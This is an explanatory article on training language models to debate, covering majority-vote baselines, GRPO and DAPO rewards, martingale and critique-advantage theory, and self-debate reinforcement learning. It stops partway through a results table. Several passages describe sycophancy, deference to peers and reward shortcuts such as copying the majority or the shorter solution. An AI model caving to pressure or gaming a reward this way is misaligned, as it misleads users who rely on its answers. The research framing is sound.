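# Training language models to learn from one another's reasoning in debate, and telling correction from conformity

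## Debate between language models, and what it means to use a peer's reasoning

In multi-agent debate, several language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again, usually ending in a vote. The participants, called agents, can be different models or copies of one model. Copies of one model can give different answers because a language model draws its words from a probability distribution. Ten runs on a hard sum, for example, may produce four different totals.

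Debate between language models began as a way of prompting models that were already trained. Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to train models to read their peers' reasoning and revise their own answers, and they report better results both in debate and when the model works alone. It is less clear what these models have learned, because a model can score higher either by checking its peers' reasoning and correcting its own or by going along with peers who are usually right.

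### The procedure

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the cooperative form of debate. One of their example problems concerns a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in all. Suppose three agents take it on (their answers here are invented):

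1. Each agent answers alone and writes out its reasoning, the rationale. Agent A gets 595. Agents B and C both read the last condition backwards, count 70 emeralds and get 385.
2. Each agent receives the other two solutions, rationales included, with a request to use them as additional information and answer the problem again.
3. Each agent writes a second-turn response. B follows A's working, rereads the condition and changes to 595. A and C keep their answers.
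4. The agents vote, and 595 wins by two to one.

A vote right after the first step would have chosen 385. During the exchange, A might also have given up its correct answer because the other two solutions disagreed with it. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat for as many rounds as the experimenter chooses.

In an older line of work, "debate" means something quite different. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements in a zero-sum game, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In their example, the agents debate where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali; Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks.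 The scheme depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game, which Irving and his co-authors left as an empirical question. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) continues this adversarial approach.

An agent that abandons its argument partway through an adversarial debate has conceded. Cooperative debate has no judge and no sides to defend, and its purpose is for agents to change their answers when they have reason to.

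### The vote that debate has to beat

A debating group has two advantages over a single model, which are that it makes several attempts at the question and that its members debate their answers. When the attempts are independent, wrong answers tend to vary while correct ones match. Majority vote uses only this first advantage, by taking the most common of the independent answers. In the notation of *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), majority vote is debate with zero rounds. The debate gain is majority-vote accuracy after debate minus majority-vote accuracy before it.

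Du and colleagues found that debate improved accuracy. They mostly used three copies of one ChatGPT model, debating for two rounds. On arithmetic expressions with six numbers, a single agent got 67.0% right, a majority vote 69.0% and debate 81.8%. On grade-school word problems, the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%. The arithmetic result is hard to dismiss, but the word-problem result is weaker because it comes from a hundred problems and the reported error margins are nearly as wide as the four-point difference. Debate also takes more compute, because every agent has to answer at least twice.

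Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with five agents on seven benchmarks, and voting did better on average. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the vote averaged 76.9% and the best of nine debate set-ups averaged 73.8%. With Llama3.1-8B, the averages were 72.4% and 69.9%. The best debate set-up with Qwen matched or slightly beat the vote on five benchmarks but lost on the two mathematical ones. It lost heavily on arithmetic, where voting had already raised the model's score from 81% to 99%, leaving debate almost no room to improve it. With Llama, the vote beat the best debate set-up on six of the seven benchmarks.

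Using the vote as a baseline also helps rule out pure majority-following. If every agent reads the others' answers and switches to the most common one, each agent's accuracy rises to that of the vote, which can look like the models are learning from each other. But the vote after debate is the same as the vote before it, so the debate gain is zero. A positive gain therefore means the agents did more than follow the majority, though they may have used another shortcut, such as adopting the longest or most certain-sounding solution, if such solutions happen to be right more often.

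### How a model learns to solve problems alone

Many reasoning models get their skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. The model attempts a problem with a known answer and earns a reward if a program finds its final answer correct. The program replaces the reward model, a second network that scores responses by learned preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied such rewards to mathematics, code and logic. The developers rewarded only correct final answers and correct formatting, and deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

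To turn rewards into changes in the model, DeepSeek-AI used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of responses to one question, and the algorithm compares each response with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how far one update can move the model, and a penalty keeps it close to a reference copy. GRPO uses the group average to estimate the expected reward, whereas an earlier algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second network to do this.

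*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses eight responses, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If six responses are right, the mean reward is (6 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.5. Every squared reward is 1, so the variance is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each right response gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. A wrong response weighs three times as much as a right one because there are a third as many wrong responses and the eight advantages sum to zero. If all eight responses are right, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the question.

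*OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on which standard deviation is used. The sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, gives advantages of +0.54 and −1.62. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all responses agree, and that some later work omits this step.

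In the basic version, every word of a response receives the same advantage. A solution that reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out receives the same reward as one with no mistakes.

In this training loop, the prompt contains only the question and no peer's solution. The rewards therefore shape how a model answers a question, and only indirectly affect what it does when two other solutions follow the question. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between training and use. Their method, self-debate reinforcement learning, adds prompts that contain conflicting solutions.

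Some direct evidence suggests that training a model alone leaves it poor at revising its answers, or makes it worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a model on single answers and then let it retry up to five times, with no feedback except a request to try again. On about 70% of the questions it never solved, it gave the same wrong answer all five times. They also compared existing models before and after reinforcement learning. The share of distinct answers across turns fell from 78.0% to 65.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model, and from 38.0% to 15.4% in a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

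Their explanation is that training concentrates probability on a few answers. The chance that two independent samples match is the sum of the squared probabilities of all answers, so if a model puts 90% on one answer, two samples will match at least 81% of the time, whether or not that answer is right. This presumably also makes copies of one model less useful to one another in a debate, since they will tend to share their mistakes.

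This evidence applies only partly to debate. "Try again" tells the model only that its answer was wrong, while a peer's solution adds new content, so a model that repeats its answer when told to try again might still make use of a peer's solution. Researchers also disagree about the remedy. The "Try Again" paper reports that including the retry request in training raises multi-turn accuracy by up to 14%, whereas *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) is much less positive, as its title indicates.

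### Sycophancy towards users, deference towards peers

A model may change its answer after reading someone else's view for reasons that have little to do with the view's merits. Researchers first studied this with views that came from users. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with a popular definition of sycophancy as a model's tendency to favor responses that align with a user's beliefs over truthful ones.

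In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) think this definition relies too much on factual error. They call a response sycophantic if the user has expressed a belief or preference, the response moves towards it, and the move weakens factual grounding, scrutiny of premises, independence or something similar. If a model shifts because the user supplied new evidence, the third condition isn't met, and they count the shift as appropriate updating. They have tested the rule only in a 48-item pilot, which they describe as preliminary. Their definition is useful for debate because it allows a response to be sycophantic without being false.

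The counterpart among models is deference, which means adopting a peer's answer because the peer holds it, without assessing the reasons. The two may have a common origin. Du and colleagues noticed that their agents were rather "agreeable" and suspected that the cause was instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training stages that make a model helpful to users. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Some debates settled on a wrong answer, which the agents then confidently affirmed.

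Deference can sometimes be reasonable, however. A peer's answer is evidence, as a competent colleague's is, and someone who cannot follow a proof may do well to trust a person who can. But the resulting accuracy comes from the peer's ability, so it lasts only as long as the peer stays reliable.

### What a changed answer can mean

A second-turn response can leave the answer unchanged, turn a right answer wrong, turn a wrong answer right, or replace one wrong answer with another. The net correction rate is the share of answers that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong. Peer adoption means switching to an answer that a peer gave. It is beneficial when it turns a wrong answer right and harmful when it turns a right answer wrong.

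These categories record where the answer ended up, but not why the model gave it. For example, in SycEval, a 2025 benchmark by Fanous and colleagues, a model answers a mathematical or medical question, and a challenger then contradicts it with growing force, first with a plain denial, then with a claim of expertise, a justification, and finally an invented citation. The benchmark counts any resulting change in correctness as sycophancy, "progressive" if the answer becomes right and "regressive" if it becomes wrong. *PARROT* (2025) gives SycEval's overall rate of sycophancy as about 58%, and most of those changes were progressive.

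*FIGS* (2026) objects that the label covers both a model that caves to pressure and one that accepts a valid challenge. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) concentrates on regressive changes, in which the model moves to a wrong answer. This is safer, but it still doesn't establish that the model caved to pressure, since it may have weighed a plausible argument carefully and misjudged it.

In a debate about the gem chest that Du and colleagues print in full, one agent first answered 225 after guessing the number of rubies. It then read a peer's solution of 595, reworked the problem, corrected the number of rubies but got the emeralds wrong, and answered 560. In the next round it wrote that it agreed with the peer and answered 595. The agent engaged with the peer's reasoning in its first revision, which was still wrong, but only expressed agreement in the second, which was correct. It may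 have checked the sum, but the text doesn't show it.

The same ambiguity appears in accuracy figures across many questions. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly on its own (its standalone accuracy) and then sees one peer's solution. A copier always takes the peer's answer. A checker switches to a correct peer's answer 70% of the time when its own answer is wrong, and to a wrong peer's answer 10% of the time when its own is right. Otherwise it keeps its answer. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the model and the peer make mistakes independently.

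| Peer's accuracy | Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net correction rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Copier | 32.0% | 12.0% | +20.0 points | 80.0% |
| 80% | Checker | 22.4% | 1.2% | +21.2 points | 81.2% |
| 40% | Copier | 16.0% | 36.0% | −20.0 points | 40.0% |
| 40% | Checker | 11.2% | 3.6% | +7.6 points | 67.6% |

With good peers, the copier gains 20 points without judging anything. Its net correction rate is the peer's accuracy minus its own, regardless of how their mistakes overlap. The right-to-wrong column distinguishes the two models better than the net rate does, and testing them with a peer that is mostly wrong distinguishes them immediately. Even when a model changes a wrong answer to its peer's right one, the peer may not be the cause, because a second attempt sometimes succeeds by itself. Careful experiments therefore also ask the model to reconsider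 without seeing any peer's response.

The near-tie in the first two rows also matters for training. A verifiable reward depends on whether the final answer is right, regardless of how the model reached it. In a training run with peers this good, the copier would be rewarded on 80.0% of questions and the checker on 81.2%, so training would put very little pressure on the model to learn to check.

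## Theory: when exchanging answers can raise accuracy

An agent that copies its peers' answers gains from debate only if those peers know more than it does. When the agents are copies of one model, none knows more than the others, so the source of any improvement is less clear. Choi and colleagues proved that, in a simple mathematical model of this case, exchanging answers does not change each agent's expected accuracy. Other theories predict an improvement because they assume that agents get something from a peer's solution besides an extra vote.

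### Beliefs as counts

In the model, each agent has a list of positive numbers, one per possible answer, which work like counts of evidence. If there are two possible answers, an agent with counts (3, 2) has three units of evidence for the correct answer and two for the wrong one. Its belief in the correct answer is that answer's share of the total, 3/5 or 0.6.

To answer, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the counts. The relative sizes of the counts set the distribution's average, and larger counts make it narrower. The agent then picks an answer at random using the probabilities it drew. Averaged over both draws, its chance of answering correctly equals its belief, so 0.6 is also its expected accuracy on that question.

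In this model, a vote among enough independent agents almost always finds the correct answer if that answer is more likely than any other single answer, even when each agent is wrong more often than right. If K is the number of possible answers and Δ is the correct answer's lead in probability over the runner-up, the guarantee applies once the number of agents exceeds K/Δ². With four options and a lead of 0.2, that takes more than 100 agents. Choi and colleagues also prove a bound for small groups whose members are each right more than half the time. For five agents who are each right 60% of the time, it guarantees only a 9.5% chance of a correct vote, while the exact chance with two possible answers is 68.3%. The theorems therefore explain why voting helps, but give little information about how much it helps five agents.

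### Why counting answers leaves the average unchanged

After each round, an agent adds one to an answer's count for every neighbour that gave it:

new counts = old counts + number of neighbours giving each answer

An agent's neighbours are itself and the other agents whose responses it reads. Suppose five agents each start with counts (3, 2) and all read one another. On average three of the five answer correctly, so the expected new counts are (6, 4) and the expected belief is still 0.6.

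The general result takes two lines. Let S be the agent's total count, p its belief in the correct answer, n the number of neighbours and q their average belief. The agent already has pS counts on the correct answer and expects nq more:

expected new belief = (pS + nq) ÷ (S + n)

If q equals p, the numerator is p(S + n) and the expected new belief is p. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. A closely related example is Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour.

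The condition q = p holds when identical agents all read one another, because they add the same counts and stay identical. The condition can fail when agents see only some of the others. Choi and colleagues give the example of three agents in a line, each starting with counts (1, 1). If only the first answers correctly, their beliefs become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The middle agent reads all three, and their average belief is about 0.38, below its own 0.4, so its expected belief falls slightly in the next round.

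The accuracy of a vote can change even when the expected belief stays constant. In the five-agent example, one exchange leaves everyone's belief between 0.3, if all five answered wrongly, and 0.8, if all five were right. Averaged over those outcomes, a vote after the exchange is correct 66.7% of the time, down from 68.3% before it. Accuracy falls because an unlucky first round now lowers all five agents' beliefs together, so the vote can no longer average out the error.

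### How well the measurements fit

To support this, Choi and colleagues plot the mean accuracy of five agents over five rounds and describe the curves as "essentially flat". Their figures for Qwen2.5-7B are below, next to the model's accuracy when it answers alone.

| Benchmark | Alone | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 54.0% | 49.4% |
| Grade-school word problems | 87.1% | 77.4% | 72.9% |
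| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 49.4% | 40.5% |
| Sentence completion | 78.8% | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| Common-sense questions | 81.5% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| Preference labelling | 47.7% | 46.1% | 45.6% |

Four of the seven rows are close to flat. Between rounds 1 and 5, accuracy falls by nine points on formal logic and by about four and a half on the two mathematical benchmarks. Accuracy on the mathematical benchmarks also starts far below what the model scores alone. In the paper's notation, round 0 is the independent answer and round 1 follows the first exchange, so the curves, which start at round 1, probably leave out the largest change. Debate seems to have made the agents worse on the two mathematical benchmarks, which a martingale does not predict.

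Some of that loss may come from how the experiment scored answers. Responses were limited to 512 tokens (word fragments) and had to end in a fixed format, so a long second-turn response might be marked wrong because it was cut short. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers to the word problems with Du and colleagues' method, debate beat the vote by 75.3% to 67.0%, but when they used their own method, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%. This difference in extraction methods may partly explain why the two papers disagree about whether debate works.

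A more direct test matched the theory more closely. Choi and colleagues reran the next round of a formal-logic debate five times and compared the average accuracy afterward with the accuracy before it. Across six comparisons, three per model, the difference was at most 2.3 percentage points. This supports neutrality on average, but it is weaker evidence for the counting mechanism, because accuracy also stays flat if nobody changes an answer, or if agents assess their peers' reasoning and make as many bad changes as good ones.

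The model predicts that debate will help if agents' updates are biased towards the truth. To test this, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to lock in any correct answer as soon as an agent gave it. Accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. Real systems don't have the answer key, so they also tried using the majority answer instead. In one version, each agent adopted the previous round's majority answer with 30% probability. Across the seven benchmarks, this raised the accuracy of two-round debate from 73.3% to 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% from voting without debate.

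### Adding the agent's own critique

Liu and colleagues, who developed self-debate reinforcement learning, think the counting model leaves out the most useful thing an agent can do with a peer's solution, which is to examine it. In their version, each agent reads the debate, forms a private critique and adds counts of its own:

new counts = old counts + critique counts + w × number of neighbours giving each answer

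The social weight w sets how much a neighbour's answer counts, and the critique counts always add up to a fixed total m, the critique mass. If the critique merely repeated the agent's existing belief, it would put mp of that mass on the correct answer. The critique advantage is the amount by which it beats this:

critique advantage = expected critique counts on the correct answer − mp

The drift theorem again assumes that the neighbours' average belief equals the agent's own. The expected count on the correct answer is then pS from before, mp plus the advantage from the critique, and wnp from the neighbours. Dividing by the new total gives:

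expected new belief = p + critique advantage ÷ (S + m + wn)

When there is no critique advantage, the model reduces to the martingale, and expected belief stays the same. Expected belief rises when the advantage is positive and falls when it is negative, which would be the explanation for the arithmetic results above under this theory.

Take the agent with counts (3, 2) again, with five neighbours whose average belief is 0.6 and a social weight of 1. Suppose its critique adds two units and puts 1.6 of them on the correct answer. Splitting them according to its old belief would have put 1.2 there, so the advantage is 0.4. The neighbours add another 3, so the expected count on the correct answer is 3 + 1.6 + 3 = 7.6 out of 12, and belief rises from 0.6 to about 0.633.

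Liu and colleagues also derive a version in which the neighbours' average belief q can differ from p. It has one more term:

wn(q − p) ÷ (S + m + wn)

This term describes the copier. If the five neighbours averaged 0.8 accuracy, an agent that did no critique would still expect to rise from 0.6 to 0.7 just by counting their answers. An increase in accuracy is therefore evidence of critique only if the peers are no better than the agent. Debate between copies of one model meets that requirement on average, so it is a cleaner test than debate with a stronger partner.

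Even then, the theory does not specify what the critique consists of. Any habit that favours the correct answer more than the agent's prior belief did will produce a positive advantage, whether that habit is careful checking or a preference for shorter solutions on a benchmark where shorter solutions are usually right. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage is hard to measure directly. They use the same symbol for the net correction rate they report after training, but that rate does not distinguish critique from copying.

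### Why the gains shrink

If the advantage stays at 0.4 in the second round, belief rises by only 0.4/19, or about 0.021. Each round adds seven more counts to the total, so the same advantage moves belief less each time. Liu and colleagues prove that if the advantage never falls below some positive number μ, the total expected gain after T rounds is at least

(μ ÷ C) × ln[(S + (T + 1)C) ÷ (S + C)], where C = m + wn

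The logarithm in the formula grows without limit, but very slowly. Because the formula is a lower bound, this slow growth alone cannot show that gains are small. The definition does set an upper limit. The critique can put at most all of its mass m on the correct answer, so the advantage cannot exceed m(1 − p) and must shrink as the belief p approaches 1. With a mass of 2, an advantage of 0.4 is impossible once belief passes 0.8.

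Keeping the advantage constant before that point is also hard, because the belief that the critique has to exceed keeps rising. In the example, the critique put 80% of its mass on the correct answer in round 1. To keep an advantage of 0.4, it would have to put 83% there in round 2 and 93% in round 12. The next table compares this with a critique that stays at 80%.

| After round | Belief if the advantage stays at 0.4 | Belief if the critique stays 80% right |
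|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| 2 | 0.654 | 0.651 |
| 5 | 0.692 | 0.677 |
| 12 | 0.735 | 0.701 |

In the right-hand column, belief approaches 0.8 but never exceeds it. The quality of the critique sets this limit, and more rounds only bring the agent slightly closer to it.

It is unclear how far this slowdown applies to real language models. In the theory, an agent keeps every count it has added, so its belief becomes harder to change with each round. In the prompts that Choi and colleagues used, an agent sees only the latest responses, including its own, so it could abandon a position as easily in round 5 as in round 1. The theory also treats responses from the same five agents as new evidence in every round.

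More rounds can also weaken the vote, because agents that read the same responses start to give the same answers. Liu and colleagues describe this with an effective number of voters:

effective voters = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their answers, taken as the highest for any pair of agents and any answer. Five independent agents count as five effective voters, but with a correlation of 0.5 they count as 5/3, or about 1.7. At that correlation, even a thousand agents count as fewer than two. The formula comes from a bound on how often the vote fails, K ÷ (effective voters × Δ²), which is too loose to be useful for small groups. With two answers that have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the bound exceeds 100% until there are at least 50 effective voters. The formula still correctly describes how correlation reduces the value of extra agents.

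Liu and colleagues use the shrinking gains and the growing correlation together to explain why accuracy rises over the first rounds and then falls. They saw this pattern on three of their four mathematical benchmarks, both with and without debate training. The explanation is plausible, but they did not measure the advantage or the correlation round by round, and the rise and fall could have other causes.

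### What the drift theorem leaves open

Liu and colleagues title one proposition "Training increases critique advantage". They show that if debate training produces an advantage of at least μ in the early rounds, expected belief will rise during those rounds. The proof is correct, but it assumes that training produces the advantage. The proposition includes no reward, gradient or description of what the model learns, so experiments are needed to determine whether rewarding correct second-turn responses creates a critique advantage.

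There is also a technical gap, because the drift theorem requires each agent's belief to match its neighbours' average. In the original model, identical agents all add the same counts, so they stay identical and meet this condition. Once each agent adds a private critique, their beliefs separate after one round, and the condition generally fails for individual agents. But if all the agents read one another and have equal total counts, the differences cancel across the group and the theorem holds for the group's average belief, which is what matters for most purposes.

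The fixed critique mass is a more serious simplification. Liu and colleagues justify it as a fixed budget, such as a set number of self-critique samples, and note that the mass could vary if the notation were more complicated. But some critiques give much stronger reasons than others. An agent that finds an arithmetic slip in a peer's solution has a nearly conclusive reason to reject that answer, however many peers gave it, while an agent that finds the solution vaguely unconvincing has hardly any reason to. With a mass of 2 and a social weight of 1, even a perfect critique counts for no more than two votes.

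### Theories in which debate beats the vote

Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion by treating a response as evidence whose strength can vary. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) restates their theory next to the martingale result. The theory assumes that a hidden concept, roughly a way of understanding the problem, generates each agent's response. After reading its peers' responses, an agent judges how likely each response would be under each concept and, for each concept, multiplies those likelihoods together.

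Suppose there are two concepts, one true and one false, which an agent at first thinks equally likely. It reads one correct solution that is 20 times likelier under the true concept, and four wrong ones that are each twice as likely under the false one. The four wrong solutions together favour the false concept by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 to 1. The odds are 20 to 16 in favour of the true one, and the agent believes it with probability 0.56, although a vote would have gone four to one the other way. If each wrong solution were three times as likely under the false concept, the odds would be 20 to 81 and the agent would side with the majority. (These numbers are invented.)

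The main condition is that at least one agent starts with a "correct seed", a response that fits the true concept better than any other. Hu and colleagues prove that expected correctness in the next round is then higher than it would be without such a response. This result compares debates with and without a seed, so it doesn't show that accuracy rises from one round to the next. Under a second theorem, the debate's final answer is more likely to be right than the initial vote, given the seed and what Yoa and colleagues call "mild regularity conditions".

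The theory also assumes that, once the concept is fixed, an agent's response does not depend on the question or on what its peers wrote. Copies of one model can badly violate this assumption, since the formula counts a mistake they share as several independent pieces of evidence. The agent also has to judge how well a rationale fits the truth, which is much the same skill that a positive critique advantage assumes.

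Yoa and colleagues think the two results describe different situations. Debate is neutral when the agents are alike and all read one another, and it corrects errors when one response carries better evidence than the rest. In their own method, a leader answers alone and then consults peers one at a time, but only if the probabilities of the words in its answer suggest that it is uncertain. They prove that this arrangement generally breaks the condition behind the martingale, which removes the guarantee of neutrality but doesn't show that accuracy will rise. By the formula with unequal neighbours, a leader becomes less accurate when it counts the answer of a worse peer.

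The theorem guarantees an improvement under three further assumptions: when the leader is uncertain, a peer provides a correct seed with at least some minimum probability; seeing one raises the chance of a correct answer by at least a fixed amount; and without one, consultation does no harm on average. The guaranteed gain over the leader alone is the product of how often the leader is uncertain, the minimum probability of a correct seed, and the minimum gain from seeing one. If the leader is uncertain on 30% of questions, finds a seed on half of those and gains 20 points from each, its accuracy rises by at least three points. The no-harm assumption covers the case that matters most for deference, in which the leader is unsure but right and the peer is confidently wrong. The theorem compares the method only with a single agent, so it does not show that the method is more accurate than a vote.

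Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, start from the answers that are available before anyone debates. They define recoverable headroom as the share of questions on which at least one agent has the correct answer but the vote picks a wrong one. The gain over the vote is then exactly:

gain = headroom × recovery rate + share with no correct answer × new-answer rate − share the vote gets right × damage rate

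The recovery rate is how often debate reaches the correct answer when the vote was wrong but a minority had it right. The new-answer rate is how often debate reaches a correct answer that nobody gave at first, and the damage rate is how often it turns a correct vote into a wrong answer. Suppose that out of 100 questions, the vote gets 70 right, a minority has the correct answer on another 18, and nobody solves the remaining 12. If debate recovers 40% of the 18, solves 5% of the 12 and damages 5% of the 70, it gains 7.2 + 0.6 − 3.5 = 4.3 correct answers. A damage rate of just over 11% would cancel the gain, because it applies to the 70 questions the vote already got right.

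This equation is true by definition, so we can't use it to predict whether debate will help, but it does distinguish two ways debate can fail. If all the copies make the same mistake, there is no headroom, and reading each other's answers carefully can't raise accuracy. If some copies answer correctly but the agents follow a wrong majority, the headroom goes unused.

To model the reading itself, Zhao and colleagues add "verified" counts to the same Dirichlet counts. These represent the evidence that a response supplies beyond its vote. Belief in the correct answer increases only if that answer's share of the verified counts is larger than the belief that the votes alone would give. This is nearly the same condition as a positive critique advantage. To overturn the majority, the correct answer's lead in verified counts must also exceed the wrong answer's lead in votes. If an agent starts out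 undecided and its peers split four to one for the wrong answer, the correct answer needs a lead of more than three verified counts, which a critique with a mass of 2 cannot supply.

Their experiments suggest that the martingale describes some models better than others. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct showed no upward drift over the rounds. The newer Qwen3-4B-Instruct stayed ahead of a vote among 20 independent samples with a matched computing budget, averaging 74.8% with ordinary debate across eight test sets, against 71.6% for the vote. Most of that difference comes from one set of 60 moral questions, on which accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. On the other seven sets, debate leads by an average of about 0.8 points.

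Zhao and colleagues ran two further experiments, one on the supply of correct answers and one on how agents interpret them. To increase the supply, they created different agents by adding small random changes to a model's weights. They then chose a group in which at least one member was likely to solve each training question, even if some members scored lower on their own. Groups chosen this way offered more correct answers and were more accurate overall. In the second experiment, they kept the proposed answers fixed and changed only the evidence that peers gave for them. Correct evidence changed both the probabilities the model assigned to the answers and its final answer, which would not happen if the model only counted votes.

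## Training one model on its own conflicting solutions

The drift theorem doesn't explain how a model would acquire a critique advantage. Self-debate reinforcement learning (SDRL) tries to develop one through training. The model reads two of its own solutions to a problem, often with different answers, and earns a reward if its next answer is correct.

Liu and colleagues posted the method on 29 January 2026 in *Prepare Reasoning Language Models for Multi-Agent Debate with Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning*. A later version, retitled *Learning from Self-Debate*, adds a larger model and a more detailed analysis of how individual answers change. The figures below come from that version. The method trains a single model that can answer alone or debate with copies of itself.

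### One training step

SDRL extends DAPO (decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimisation), a variant of GRPO that Yu and colleagues published in 2025. A training step runs as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each of a large set of maths problems. A program gives each solution +1 or −1 for its final answer.
2. DAPO discards every problem whose eight solutions are all right or all wrong. It starts with more problems than it needs, so a full batch of 256 remains.
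3. SDRL picks 128 of these problems at random and chooses two of the eight solutions to each as a debate pair.
4. The model reads the problem and the pair and writes several second-turn responses. The same program scores them.
5. The algorithm computes advantages among responses to the same prompt, puts the first solutions and the second-turn responses into one batch, and updates the model on both.

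Discarding these problems saves effort because they give GRPO no training signal. It also ensures that every remaining problem has at least one right and one wrong solution to choose from.

DAPO also caps updates differently from basic GRPO. The cap compares a token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote the response. In the settings Liu and colleagues used, training stops raising the probability of a token in a good response once it has risen by 28%, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a bad response once it has fallen by 20%. The looser upper limit lets rare tokens gain more probability, which helps keep the model's answers varied. Every token in a group of responses counts equally, so a long solution influences the update more than a short one. Solutions that come within 2,048 tokens of the length limit of about 8,200 tokens incur a penalty.

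SDRL can choose the debate pair in two ways. Random pairing takes any two of the eight solutions. Frequency-based pairing takes one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common. If six solutions are right and the other two share a wrong answer, random pairing picks one right and one wrong solution 43% of the time, two right ones 54% and two wrong ones 4%. Frequency-based pairing always picks one right and one wrong solution in this case.

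The prompt presents the pair as a conversation, with one solution as the model's own previous answer and the other as another agent's, although the model wrote both. The model must list the points where the solutions conflict, criticise the steps behind each conflict, and switch if the other agent is right and its previous answer was wrong. Otherwise it must defend its previous answer. Either way, it must finish with a complete solution. Liu and colleagues randomise the order in frequency-based pairs because the most common answer is usually right, and the model could learn to pick it by position if the order were fixed.

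The critique is not rewarded. A response that omits it, or that calls a correct step wrong, still receives the full reward if its final answer is right.

### What earns the reward

| Model's previous answer | Other agent's answer | What earns +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeping the answer |
| Wrong | Right | Switching |
| Right | Right | Keeping the shared answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Finding an answer that neither solution gives |

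Suppose the model's previous answer is wrong, the other agent's is right, and two of eight second-turn responses switch. Those two get an advantage of +1.73 and the six that stay get −0.58, so training makes switching more likely. When the model's previous answer is the right one, training makes switching less likely. Because the order of the solutions is random, these effects cancel over many pairs, and training favors neither position. When exactly one solution is right, a model that always switches or never switches is right half the time.

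This removes the simplest form of deference, but some shortcuts remain, such as choosing the shorter solution if shorter ones are usually right. Randomising the order also doesn't hide which answer is more popular. A model that gives one answer 60% of the time when working alone will probably still find that answer more likely when it reads the pair, and the more popular answer is right more often than not. An agent that followed this preference would move towards the majority answer without examining the reasoning.

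The model can also ignore both solutions and start again. On a problem where six of the eight first solutions were right, a fresh attempt succeeds about 75% of the time. Solving the problem again can be a sensible check, but it doesn't use the peer's work.

Only random pairing produces pairs in which both solutions are right. Liu and colleagues include them so that the model learns to confirm an answer as well as to revise one. But these pairs also reward the model for accepting an answer because both solutions agree on it. It is harder for the model to learn that two agents can agree and both be wrong. If six of eight solutions share a mistake, 15 of the 28 possible pairs agree on it and only one pair agrees on the right answer. The model learns from a pair that shares the mistake only if at least one second-turn response avoids it, because otherwise all the advantages are zero.

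Frequency-based pairing always selects two different answers. Neither rule shows the model several peers who agree with each other but disagree with it, which is when conformity is most likely to matter in a debate among five agents. Liu and colleagues chose pairs to save compute, and they expect the skill to carry over to larger groups.

The second-turn responses provide most of their training signal early. As training continues, more debate prompts produce responses that are all right or all wrong. SDRL drops these prompts without drawing replacements, so the second turn adds only a modest amount of computation.

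### Results in debate

Liu and colleagues trained three open models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 math problems. The baseline for each model was the same model after 200 steps of DAPO without debate pairs.

For the main test, five copies of a model answered, read one another's responses and answered again. The test used Choi and colleagues' code and their short prompt, which presents the other responses as advice for revising the answer and doesn't ask for a critique. The wording and the number of peers therefore differed from those in training, so any improvement has to carry over to the new conditions.

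The four test sets are MATH500, which has 500 problems, and three from American mathematics competitions. Of those three, AMC23 has 40 problems, and AIME24 and AIME25 have 30 each. The table gives the average percentage over the four sets.

| Model | Training | First vote | Vote after debate | Debate gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | DAPO | 32.8 | 33.6 | +0.8 |
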